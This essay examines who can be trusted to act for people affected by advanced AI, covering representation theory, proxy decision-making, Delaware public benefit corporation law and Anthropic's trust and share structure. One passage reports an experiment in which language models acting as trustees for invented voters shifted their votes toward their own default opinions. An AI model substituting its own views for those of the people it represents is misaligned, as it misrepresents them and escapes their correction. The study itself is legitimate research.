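# Who can be trusted to act for the people advanced AI will affect: the incentives of developers, governments, users and independent bodies

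## Standing in for people who cannot choose their representative

A proxy is a person or body that decides or speaks for others who cannot do so themselves, as parents do for infants and relatives do for patients in a coma. The companies that develop advanced AI, the governments that regulate it, the people who use it and the independent bodies that test it have all claimed to act for everyone it will affect. Many of those people have no power over any of the four groups. Some do not exist yet, and others do not use the products and so have no subscription to cancel. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February, 51% said they did not use AI chatbots.

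People not yet born cannot appoint a representative, watch what it does, sue it or vote it out. In *Democracy and Future Generations* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Iñigo González-Ricoy, a political philosopher at the University of Barcelona, explains that we ordinarily attribute a parliament's acts to its voters because they authorised it and can hold it to account. Future generations can do neither. A proxy could try to represent only their interests, but it knows little about what those interests will be, and they will conflict both between generations and within each one. González-Ricoy does not think these problems rule out representing future generations, and Israel, Hungary and Wales have each set up an official guardian for them. González-Ricoy also cites the philosopher Anja Karnein's worry that such guardians may find it convenient to push their own agenda in the name of people who cannot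 contradict them.

### Claims, instructions and judgement

Many people speak for others without being elected to do so. *The Representative Claim* (Saward, 2006) therefore treats representation as a claim that somebody makes and others accept or reject. A maker tells an audience that a subject (the would-be representative) stands for an object (a picture of the people represented). The object relates to a referent, the actual people. Suppose the head of an AI company tells legislators, investors and newspaper readers that the company is the protector of a humanity that wants new medicines soon. The chief executive is the maker, the company is the subject, the humanity that wants new medicines soon is the object, and the people addressed are the audience. The referent is several billion people and their descendants, many of whom may want something else.

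The scheme separates the audience from the people represented, which is useful here because legislators can accept the company's claim and write it into law before most of the represented have heard of it. Saward's safeguard is what he calls "reading back", in which anyone whom a claim describes can dispute it and ask, in his words, "who are you to tell me what I want?" The unborn cannot do this, and living people can object for them only by making a rival claim that the unborn cannot dispute either.

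A representative has to decide how closely to follow the wishes of the people it represents. A delegate does what they ask, while a trustee does what it judges best for them. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role to the electors of Bristol in 1774, in a speech that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* quotes: "Your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". Hanna Pitkin, whose *The Concept of Representation* (1967) still shapes the debate, sided with neither view. Pitkin argued that representatives must act independently and in the interest of the represented, but in a way the represented would not object to, so their wishes must always be at least potentially relevant.

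Future generations cannot give instructions, so anyone who acts for them has to be a trustee rather than a delegate. Living non-users could instruct a delegate if they were asked. Bristol's voters could vote Burke out if they disliked his judgement, and he gave up the seat in 1780 when he faced defeat, but people not yet born cannot remove a trustee. Saward objects that both roles assume the represented have fixed, knowable interests, when in practice representatives help to define them. A trustee for people who do not yet exist does nearly all of the defining, and so has more to decide than Burke did.

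### Choosing a proxy when nobody can punish it

Economists describe the same arrangement as a relation between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. The principal-agent problem is that the agent has its own aims and usually knows more than the principal about what it is doing. The standard remedy is to monitor the agent, reward good conduct and punish bad. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge, in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (2008), calls this the sanctions model and compares it with a selection model, in which the principal looks for an agent who already wants the same things and has a verifiable reputation for competence and honesty, and then supervises that agent relatively little. The more likely the two are to share aims, the more sense it makes for the principal to put effort into choosing the agent rather than supervising it afterwards.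 Selection works best when the agent faces decisions that nobody can foresee, is hard to monitor, and needs flexibility.

AI development meets those conditions fairly well. A representative's motives also matter more when the people represented cannot punish them at all. Someone born in 2090 cannot correct a bad choice of representative at the next election, as a voter can, and has to live with the results.

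The unborn cannot select a representative either. Somebody alive now, perhaps a founder or a minister, has to choose a proxy for them, and that person is also an agent whose motives the unborn have not vetted. Mansbridge holds that the two models always mix in practice, with selection at the core and sanctions at the periphery, so outsiders have to supply the sanctions for a proxy of the unborn. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, in work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, list seven ways of holding international bodies to account, most of which need nothing from the beneficiaries. Superiors can dismiss, funders can withhold money, courts can punish, and peer organisations can criticise. Mansbridge prefers that representatives account for themselves by explaining their reasons. A written explanation can at least survive until the people it concerns are able to read it, although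 they will be too late to sanction its author.

### Being trusted and being trustworthy

Choosing an agent by reputation only works if the reputation is deserved. In *What we don't understand about trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2013) makes this point against the common complaint that society needs to "rebuild trust". Her example is the people who misplaced their trust by handing their savings to Bernard Madoff, the American financier who ran an enormous fraud. O'Neill argues that we should aim to trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the rest. Trust is an attitude held by the person who gives it, while trustworthiness depends on whether the person who receives it is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand.

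Opinion polls measure the attitude. In May 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult asked 1,501 American adults whom they trusted to make decisions about AI, and published the answers with a Washington forum in Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). Independent scientists came out ahead: 54% trusted them "a lot" or "some", against 47% for the general public, 41% for state governments and 36% for Congress. Only 13% trusted the chief executives of AI companies a lot, and 34% trusted them not at all. (Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the sponsors of the network's annual gala, so the poor showing of the chief executives is unlikely to be the organiser's doing.)

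Answers to another question in the same poll show that such figures are only loosely related to trustworthiness. Morning Consult asked whether people would trust their member of Congress or an AI company's chief executive more to judge AI regulation. Overall, 34% chose their member of Congress and 26% chose the chief executive, with 40% unsure. Among the 18% of respondents who use AI several times a day, 44% chose the chief executive and 34% their member of Congress. The chief executives have the same incentives whichever group is answering. Heavy users may understand the companies better, or they may just like the product, and the poll results don't show which. The poll also does not establish who would pay the independent scientists.

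### Five questions to put to a proxy

To judge trustworthiness one has to look at the position the proxy is in. Five questions cover most of what matters:

1. What does the proxy stand to gain or lose, and do its gains come at the beneficiaries' expense?
2. Who appoints it and who pays it? A proxy has reason to please whoever decides on its next term or its next budget.
3. Who can enforce its duty? The law sometimes imposes a fiduciary duty, which is a duty to act with loyalty and care in another's interest, but somebody alive must have the right to go to court over it.
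4. How far ahead does it look? Politicians answer to voters every few years, and listed American companies report to investors every quarter.
5. What can it know, and what can it do? A well-informed proxy with no power to stop anything is a commentator.

The share of the harm a developer would bear can determine whether it releases a risky model. In an invented example, releasing a model will earn its developer $1 billion and carries a 1% chance of a disaster that costs other people $1 trillion. The example omits the benefits to users, which would complicate the sum without changing its logic. The expected harm is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, which is ten times the gain. But the developer bears only part of that harm, through lawsuits, fines and lost business. If its share is 5%, it expects to lose $0.5 billion and come out $0.5 billion ahead, so it releases the model. It holds back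 only if its share is above 10%, because 10% of the expected harm equals the $1 billion it would earn.

Suppose the disaster, if it happens, is 20 years away, and the developer discounts the future at 7% a year, as a firm might when weighing an investment. A dollar lost in 20 years then counts as 1/1.07²⁰, or about 26 cents, today. The developer now values the expected harm at about $2.6 billion instead of $10 billion, and the share of the harm it must bear before it holds back rises to about 39%. Stricter law may not close the gap, because a company worth $50 billion can lose at most $50 billion, or 5% of $1 trillion, whatever damages a court awards.

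The same calculation shows why selection is attractive. If the developer has its 5% share but also counts each dollar strangers lose as a 6-cent loss to itself, it will not release immediately, since the break-even point is about 5.3 cents. With the 20-year delay and the same discounting, it would have to count each dollar at about 35 cents. Moderate goodwill can therefore deter release as effectively as a very large liability, provided the developer judges the risk correctly. If it sincerely puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 2,000 when the true figure is 1 in 100, it expects $0.5 billion of harm and would go ahead even if it cared about strangers as much as itself.

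### When the motives are good

Medical researchers have tested how well proxies do when their motives are close to ideal. When a patient can no longer decide on treatment, a close relative often decides instead. Under the standard of "substituted judgement", the relative should choose what the patient would have chosen. Researchers cannot ask an unconscious patient, so they ask patients in advance which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as being on a ventilator after a major stroke. They separately ask the patients' relatives to predict the answers.

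David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies of this kind in a systematic review. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reports that the studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers, and that more than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to save or sustain life. Surrogates predicted correctly 68% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 72%. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* puts their accuracy at 79% in scenarios about the patient's current health but 58%, not far above chance for a yes-or-no question, in scenarios about dementia, where relatives had to imagine the patient in a condition neither of them had known.

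*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* notes that surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than next of kin assigned by law, which suggests that careful selection will not solve the problem by itself. Talking beforehand did not reliably help either. According to *I Wish I Knew*, its one clear effect was that fewer surrogates said they did not know. Surrogates seem to err partly because they cannot fully set aside their own wishes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found this even in people who believed they should follow their partner's wishes, and traced some of the errors to differences in how much risk each partner would accept. These choices were hypothetical, and real patients may change their minds. Still, guessing the wishes of a spouse of forty years is far easier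 than guessing those of future generations, as a proxy for them would have to do.

A language model might seem to escape some of this, since it has no wishes of its own about the patient or the voter. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, put models in the proxy's role and found something that looks rather like the relatives' mistake. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters. Four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, then voted on policy proposals for each voter. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how well off the person would be after a "yes" and after a "no", in each of six five-year periods, and chose the option with the higher total:

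U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Here u₀ is the score for the first five years and u₅ is the score for the last five. The weight α sets how much the future counts. When α is near 1, the last period matters almost as much as the first. The developer's 7% a year in the release example would correspond to an α of about 0.71. A simpler version of the trustee weighed one short-term score against one long-term score.

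On subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food, giving more weight to the long term generally moved the votes towards the experts' view. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% of the imaginary voters to nearly 100%. The exception was the small model GPT-4o-mini, whose answers on modified food and tariffs changed with the wording of the proposal. On contested subjects, such as immigration and the minimum wage, the votes moved towards each model's default, the answer it gave when no voter was described. Agreement with the default rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. Votes cast for people who had disagreed with the default moved furthest. Across the models, votes for Republican profiles on contested subjects matched the default 19% of the time when the model acted as a delegate and nearly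 62% when it acted as a trustee, while the figure for Democratic profiles fell from 92% to 86%.

Fulay and colleagues point out that on the five subjects with expert consensus, every model's default view already matched the experts'. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a trustee that reasoned from the evidence from one that fell back on its own opinion. The models are also older ones. Because the voters were invented, nobody could ask them whether the trustee's votes had served them better.

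## What a legal duty of loyalty changes: company directors and financial advisers

Stockholders rarely know enough to run the companies they own, so they elect directors to do it for them. Directors owe the company two legal duties. The duty of loyalty forbids them from putting their own interests ahead of the company's, for instance by selling it a building at an inflated price. The duty of care requires them to gather the relevant information and think before deciding. Much of the American case law on these duties comes from Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic, like many large companies, are incorporated.

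An ordinary Delaware director owes these duties to the corporation and its stockholders. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Meta stockholder James McRitchie argued that directors also owe duties to stockholders as diversified investors, who hold shares in many other companies. Directors would then have had to consider much of the wider economy, since diversified investors suffer when one company profits by damaging the others. Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) dismissed the suit. According to the law firm Kramer Levin's *Court Dismisses Stockholder Suit Against Meta*, directors serve stockholders as investors in that one company and need not protect their holdings elsewhere.

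Directors may still treat staff, customers and neighbours well, but the courts say directors consider other groups "only instrumentally", as a means to long-term value for stockholders. Greco and Guarnera (2026), two Delaware corporate lawyers, quote this formula in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*.

In practice, the business judgment rule gives directors a lot of room. A court presumes that they informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision served the company. It will not overrule them if the decision had any rational business purpose. A plaintiff can overcome the presumption by showing, for example, that most of the directors had a personal interest in the matter, and the directors must then prove that the decision was entirely fair. Courts normally uphold charitable gifts and generous wages. They would very probably also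 uphold an AI company's decision to spend six more months testing a model if the board recorded that a disaster would ruin the company's reputation. The decision would be harder to defend if the board recorded that the delay would cost stockholders money and was meant to benefit people with no connection to the company.

### Craigslist's directors in court

Two directors of Craigslist, the American classified-advertising site, took roughly that position at trial. Craig Newmark, the founder, and Jim Buckmaster, the chief executive, ran the site as a community service with about 34 employees. Listings were free except for job advertisements in some cities and apartment listings in New York. In 2004 a third stockholder, who had wanted the site to make more money, sold out to eBay. eBay paid $32 million, half to the seller and $8 million each to Newmark and Buckmaster, and now owned 28.4% of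 Craigslist.

In 2007 eBay launched a competing site in the United States, as its agreement with the other two allowed. They asked it to sell its stake, and it refused. On 1 January 2008 they responded with three measures:

- They staggered the elections to the three-person board, so that eBay could no longer be sure of a seat.
- They offered new shares to any stockholder who gave Craigslist first refusal on its existing ones. Both men accepted, eBay declined, and its stake shrank to 24.9%.
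- They adopted a "poison pill", a plan that makes it ruinously expensive to build up a large holding. It kept eBay from buying more shares and from selling its stake as a single block.

Newmark and Buckmaster defended the pill as a way to protect Craigslist's public-service mission after their deaths, when their heirs might sell to eBay. In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, Chancellor Chandler (2010) struck it down. The two men had made no serious attempt to prove that the site's culture benefited stockholders, and he found that their real motive was to punish eBay for competing. He admired their wish to serve communities, but held that a for-profit company with other investors was the wrong vehicle for pure philanthropy. Its directors had to promote its value for stockholders: "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." He also cancelled the share offer but let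 the staggered board stand, since eBay had given up its veto over such changes when it chose to compete.

The ruling left Craigslist's free listings alone. Chandler pointed out that Newmark and Buckmaster could keep the site as it was for as long as they held a majority. They could not use a poison pill to bind their successors, which is discouraging for anyone who wants a company to protect people over several generations. How far founders could avoid this limit by agreement is still disputed. *Delaware Chancery Weighs In on Maximizing Shareholder Value* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) explains that some commentators cite the Craigslist case as proof that stockholder value is a mandatory goal, while others think it is a default that founders and investors can adjust. The post describes the Court of Chancery's own answer as provisional.

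### Selling Twitter

The duty to stockholders is strictest when a board sells the company. Under the 1986 *Revlon* ruling, directors who have decided to sell control must seek the best price reasonably available. While a company stays independent, its directors can argue that kindness to staff will benefit stockholders later. Stockholders who sell their shares for cash would not receive that later benefit.

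In 2022 Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion. Twitter's board told stockholders in a filing that the deal was in the best interests of "Twitter and its stockholders" (quoted in Fox Business, *Twitter board unanimously recommends Musk's takeover bid*). *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders under the Bus* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo, 2023) examines whose interests the board bargained for. Stockholders received an average premium of 38% over the company's earlier market value, worth more than $10 billion to those other than Musk. The board also secured the right to ask a court to make Musk complete the purchase. When technology shares fell and he tried to withdraw, Twitter sued to enforce that right, and he paid the full price. But the board did not seek extra compensation for employees he might dismiss, or even an informal promise about the mission and values Twitter had advertised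 for years.

Commentators disagree about whether the law left Twitter's directors any choice. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that Musk's offer was so far above the advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached the directors' duty. Bebchuk and colleagues reply that the duty to get the best price begins only once a board has decided to sell. Until it signed, the board could have kept its poison pill in place and insisted on, say, larger severance payments. There was no rival bidder to undercut such a bargain. A response on a corporate-law blog, *The Horror! The Horror!*, calls it unsurprising that the directors' duties conflicted with their public pledges.

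Bebchuk and colleagues make the stronger argument about timing, although after the Craigslist case a board that held out purely for its staff's benefit would have taken some legal risk. The directors did not test how much legal freedom they had to do so. They and the executives also stood to receive large sums from the deal.

### Delaware's public benefit corporation

Since 2013, Delaware has also let founders form a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic both take this form. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sets out this duty but also limits it considerably.

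The company's charter must identify at least one specific public benefit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Anthropic's outside counsel Morley, Berger and Simmerman, reports that Anthropic's is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors must then balance three things: the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit in the charter. People can belong to the second group without having a contract with the company or buying anything from it, so the group includes a translator who has never used a chatbot but loses work to one. The rules don't specify whether it also includes people not yet born, or how much weight directors should give each of the three.

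Under the next provision, directors owe no duty to any of these people on account of their interest in the balance. They owe it only to the stockholders and the corporation, and they satisfy it automatically if a decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that nobody of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. Lawyers call this a safe harbor. A director who owns the company's stock still counts as disinterested, unless the holding would create a conflict in an ordinary company. So a director with most of their wealth in an AI developer's shares can decide how to weigh the value of those shares against everybody else's safety.

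The company must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years. The report must include objectives, standards of measurement and facts about the company's success. The board chooses the objectives and standards. The company does not have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balance. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, they need the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. For an unlisted company worth $500 billion, 2% is $10 billion. Once the same company is listed, $2 million is enough. That is 0.0004% of the company, and a group of campaigners could raise it. An earlier version of the rule, Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2018), provided only that holders who met the threshold could bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf.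 The current text bars holders below the threshold from bringing any suit to enforce the balance.

In a derivative suit, the campaigners must also generally have owned their shares when the board did what they object to, and any damages go to the company. The directors would seldom have to pay. A charter can exempt them from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. A failure to balance does not count as either unless there was a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise.

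The translator cannot bring such a case, because the duty to balance gives no right to sue to the people the company is supposed to benefit. People injured by a company's product can sue it for negligence, but they could do that whatever the company's legal form.

### The first ruling

A court first addressed these duties in a written decision on 29 July 2026, when Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook decided *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. The law firm Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) gives the fullest account. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that provides student loans, was about to run short of the cash its lenders required it to hold. Two of those lenders, which already owned about a quarter of the stock, offered to lend it roughly $28 million in a deal that would let them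 convert their debt into shares. Conversion could raise their stake to nearly 85% and cut everyone else's from 74.5% to 15%. A committee of three directors with no stake in the deal hired its own advisers, looked for alternatives and approved the deal. Stockholders did not vote on it, and some sued.

Cook held that *Revlon*'s best-price duty does not bind the directors of a public benefit corporation, because they cannot both maximise the price and balance it against the other interests they must consider. He left open whether a court could still ask if their balancing was reasonable. The stockholders lost on the safe harbor. They had conceded that the committee was disinterested and complained only that it had not searched hard enough for a better price. Cook reasoned that this was not enough, because directors must inform themselves about all three interests and the complaint concerned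 only one. The stockholders argued late in the case that no balancing had taken place, but offered no support. To show that no sensible person would have approved the deal, they would have had to prove that MPower received essentially nothing in return.

The ruling may help outsiders indirectly. A stockholder angry about a price now has a reason to look into how the board treated everyone else, if only to keep the lawsuit from being dismissed. Boards can easily prepare for that by recording in their minutes that they considered each interest, as Greco and Guarnera advise. The new form probably didn't decide the case for MPower's directors, though. Cook added that he would "almost certainly" have dismissed the claim anyway under a 2025 law that protects conflicted deals at any Delaware company when disinterested directors approve them.

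### Permission to hold back

The case for the form is that it makes costly restraint lawful. In the earlier example of a model that would earn its developer $1 billion and do $10 billion of expected harm to others, an ordinary board that held back would need to argue that doing so was good for stockholders in the long run. The board of a public benefit corporation can simply give the harm as its reason. It can also turn down a rich buyer whom it considers reckless. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) puts it strongly: directors "can and must" balance. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco conclude that an informed and disinterested board should have "significant protection and flexibility". (Simmerman also helped to design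 the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board.)

The same protection covers a board that releases the model. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, objects that the board decides both how to weigh the interests and what to report about the results (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). Stockholders generally dislike the form too, according to ABC News, because it shifts power from them to the board. The more serious objection is that stockholders lose some of their control over directors and nobody else gains it.

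Directors have had similar freedom before, and the record is poor. Many American states have constituency statutes, which allow directors to consider employees, customers and communities when they sell a company. Bebchuk and colleagues cite two earlier studies that two of them co-wrote. One covered acquisitions of more than 100 public companies under such statutes between 2000 and 2019, and the other covered more than 120 acquisitions in the first two years of the Covid pandemic. In both, corporate leaders generally disregarded employees, customers and communities when they negotiated the terms. Directors of a public benefit corporation are required, not just allowed, to balance these groups' interests with those of shareholders, but no outsider can enforce that requirement, so it is little stronger than permission.

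However, the companies in those studies had not chosen a public mission, and founders who do choose one may appoint different directors. The listed public benefit corporations that ABC News mentions, including the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than the leading AI developers. Even if they behaved unusually well, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was the legal form or the kind of people who adopt it.

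### Annuity sales across state borders

Financial advice offers a cleaner test, because some advisers' legal duty depends on the state they work in. Investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty under federal law, but whether brokers owe one has depended on each state's court decisions. Both may sell deferred annuities, contracts in which a saver pays an insurer now for income later. The seller often earns a commission, which may be higher on a product that is worse for the saver.

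*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) uses this variation to compare individual annuity sales across state borders, where markets are similar but brokers' duties differ. The duty raised risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points. After 20 years, $100,000 growing at 4.25% a year instead of 4% would be worth about $10,800 more. The duty also reduced the entry of affected firms by 16%.

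The duty could have produced those two results in two ways. It could add fixed costs, such as paperwork and compliance staff, that drive some firms out of the market without giving the rest any reason to advise better. It could also make bad advice more expensive for the firm that gives it, since the client can sue. Bhattacharya and colleagues built a model of the market to separate the two effects and found both. In their simulations, making the duty stricter kept improving the quality of advice.

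So a duty of loyalty can make a worthwhile difference to what people do. But the annuity buyer has returns that an expert can calculate, a contract with a named firm and the option of hiring a lawyer. The translator has none of these, and someone born in 2090 will not have them in time. Almost any saver also wants a better return at the same risk, whereas the people AI affects want different things, so it is much harder to show that a board has served them badly. In the annuity market, the cost of being sued for poor service accounted for part of the duty's effect, but Delaware's statute spares directors the cost of such suits by outsiders.

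A state's fiduciary rule also applies to every broker who does business there, whatever the firm's corporate form, whereas developers choose whether to become public benefit corporations. One that does so and holds back a profitable model may lose business to a competitor with an ordinary charter, and a stricter duty on public benefit corporations alone could increase that disadvantage. Charity law partly addresses the problem of absent beneficiaries by letting a state's attorney general go to court on their behalf, but the public benefit corporation statute gives nobody that role.

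## Anthropic and the trust that elects most of its board

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to give outsiders a representative, which the public benefit corporation statute does not provide. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over prices and terms, but the general public has no contract with it and cannot charge it for the damage it does. Anthropic thought AI might do more uncompensated damage, and more uncompensated good, than any earlier product. Only stockholders can elect or remove directors, so Anthropic created a stockholder with no money at stake and gave it the power to elect most of the board.

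### The 2023 design

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees, none of whom may have a financial stake in Anthropic. It is a purpose trust, which under Delaware law serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. The trustees must use their powers to make sure Anthropic responsibly strikes the balance required of a public benefit corporation. Because the trust has no named beneficiaries, a translator who loses work to a chatbot has no obvious right to sue the trustees.

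Anthropic issued the trust a new class of stock, Class T, which let the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. The share of the board they elected would grow as time passed and the company raised money, reaching a majority within four years. Anthropic also had to warn the trust before taking certain steps that could greatly change the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gives two examples from a later version of the charter: handing over a sufficiently capable model and transferring most of the shares.

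Anthropic wanted the trustees to handle extreme events and to make sure its leaders had reason to check new models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. It did not expect them to take part in ordinary commercial decisions. It called the trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to anyone else.

The trustees could normally agree changes to the rules with the board or with the other stockholders. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the rules without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed to this "failsafe" and objected that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic defended the failsafe by saying that people rarely get such a structure right at the first attempt. The required supermajority would also rise as the trust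 gained power.

### Who votes on what since the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The next day the company announced that the offering had closed, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company kept about $117 billion after fees, including the proceeds of a private sale to seven technology companies. Press estimates valued the whole company at roughly $1.5 trillion.

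Anthropic now has five classes of stock. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, describes what each one does.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, including those for the other three directors | None |
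| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | None |
| A | The public, founders and other holders | The remaining 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |

Anthropic can sell any amount of new stock without reducing the founders' 50.1% of the vote. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast those votes, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, therefore need the support of two others. If no majority of founders agrees, the founders' votes are split in the same proportions as the public's, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Anthropic warns Class A buyers in its prospectus that they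 generally cannot change the result of any vote, "regardless of how they vote".

Founder control of this kind is common. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founders with a majority of the votes can usually elect the whole board, but Anthropic's elect three of its seven directors. Unlike Craigslist's directors, who imposed their arrangement on eBay, Anthropic's founders did not impose theirs on unwilling partners. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' votes, and the public bought its shares after the warning.

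The trust's share has no expiry date, but the founders' share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days. Class A holders would then control the general vote, but they could not change the board quickly because it would split into three groups of directors with three-year terms, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains.

### Delaying a model

Suppose Anthropic has a new model ready, but its testers find signs that it could help people attack power grids and want three more months to fix it. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17.0 billion. If the delay cost a tenth of that, Anthropic would lose $1.7 billion, or about 1.5% of what it kept from the listing.

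If the executives want the delay, they can order it. Stockholders cannot vote them out, because the founders have the majority of votes. Investors with $2 million of stock, about 24,000 shares at the offer price, could sue, but they would have to overcome the safe harbor. Amazon and Google have no vote. In their letter to investors, the founders reserve the option to move more slowly for safety, even if competitors gain. Vonk notes that they give the example of a model they first held back from wide release because its cyber capabilities had advanced too far.

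It is much harder to force a delay on executives who want to release. The S-1 denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, observes. They would have to work through the board:

1. The trustees advise the executives to wait, and the executives refuse.
2. The trustees ask the four directors they elected to put the matter to a vote. These directors may disagree with the trustees.
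3. If they do disagree, the trustees can remove them and elect others.
4. Four directors outvote three and order the delay. If the chief executive still refuses, the board can appoint a new one.

This could easily take longer than the release. According to Zinner, one of the trust's four seats also needs an additional approval, so the trustees may not be able to fill all four as they like. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive had the casting vote if the board was tied, unless he had a conflict of interest. If one of the trust's seats had been empty and the board had split three to three on the delay, the chief executive, who wanted to release the model, would have had the deciding vote.

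Theo Francis of the Wall Street Journal wrote that the trust can also block important decisions, in an article that appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). On loops' narrower reading of the pre-listing charter, the trust only receives advance notice of such decisions, and the directors it elects would have to block them.

The founders cannot defeat the trust's directors with their 50.1% alone, since general votes do not fill those seats. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, employees could decide a serious dispute between the trustees and the founders. Many of them will know more about the model than the trustees do, but they also own ordinary shares, so a delay costs them money. They also have some reason to stay on good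 terms with the company. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, an employee who leaves for a competitor loses the Class E stock.

People who depend on the power grid have no say in the decision unless one of these groups takes their side, and the trustees have the least to lose by doing so.

### Choosing the trustees

Zinner, working from the final prospectus, reports that the trustees appoint their own successors by majority vote and must first notify the board's nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed indefinitely, so the simplest way to remove one is to wait until the term runs out.

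Management is more involved in this process than the word "independent" suggests. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Anthropic later described new trustees as selected by the existing ones "in consultation with Anthropic". Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee that receives notice of appointments. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls, and KSL reports that Anthropic used the trust's power over the board to qualify for the exemption. Notice gives Amodei, one of the founders, a chance to object before the trustees commit themselves, though not a veto.

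The alternatives to self-selection are worse. Investors would pick trustees who care about returns, and a government might pick trustees who care about its own access to the technology. But if self-selected trustees gradually become too friendly with management, no outsider has the power to replace them.

The ban on a financial stake only partly guards against that. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. A trustee who owns no shares but hopes for a job at the company still has a reason to please its executives, though there is no sign that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee.

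None of the present trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. He is the only one left of the original five trustees, who included the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Anthropic announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, in July 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October. The fifth seat was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

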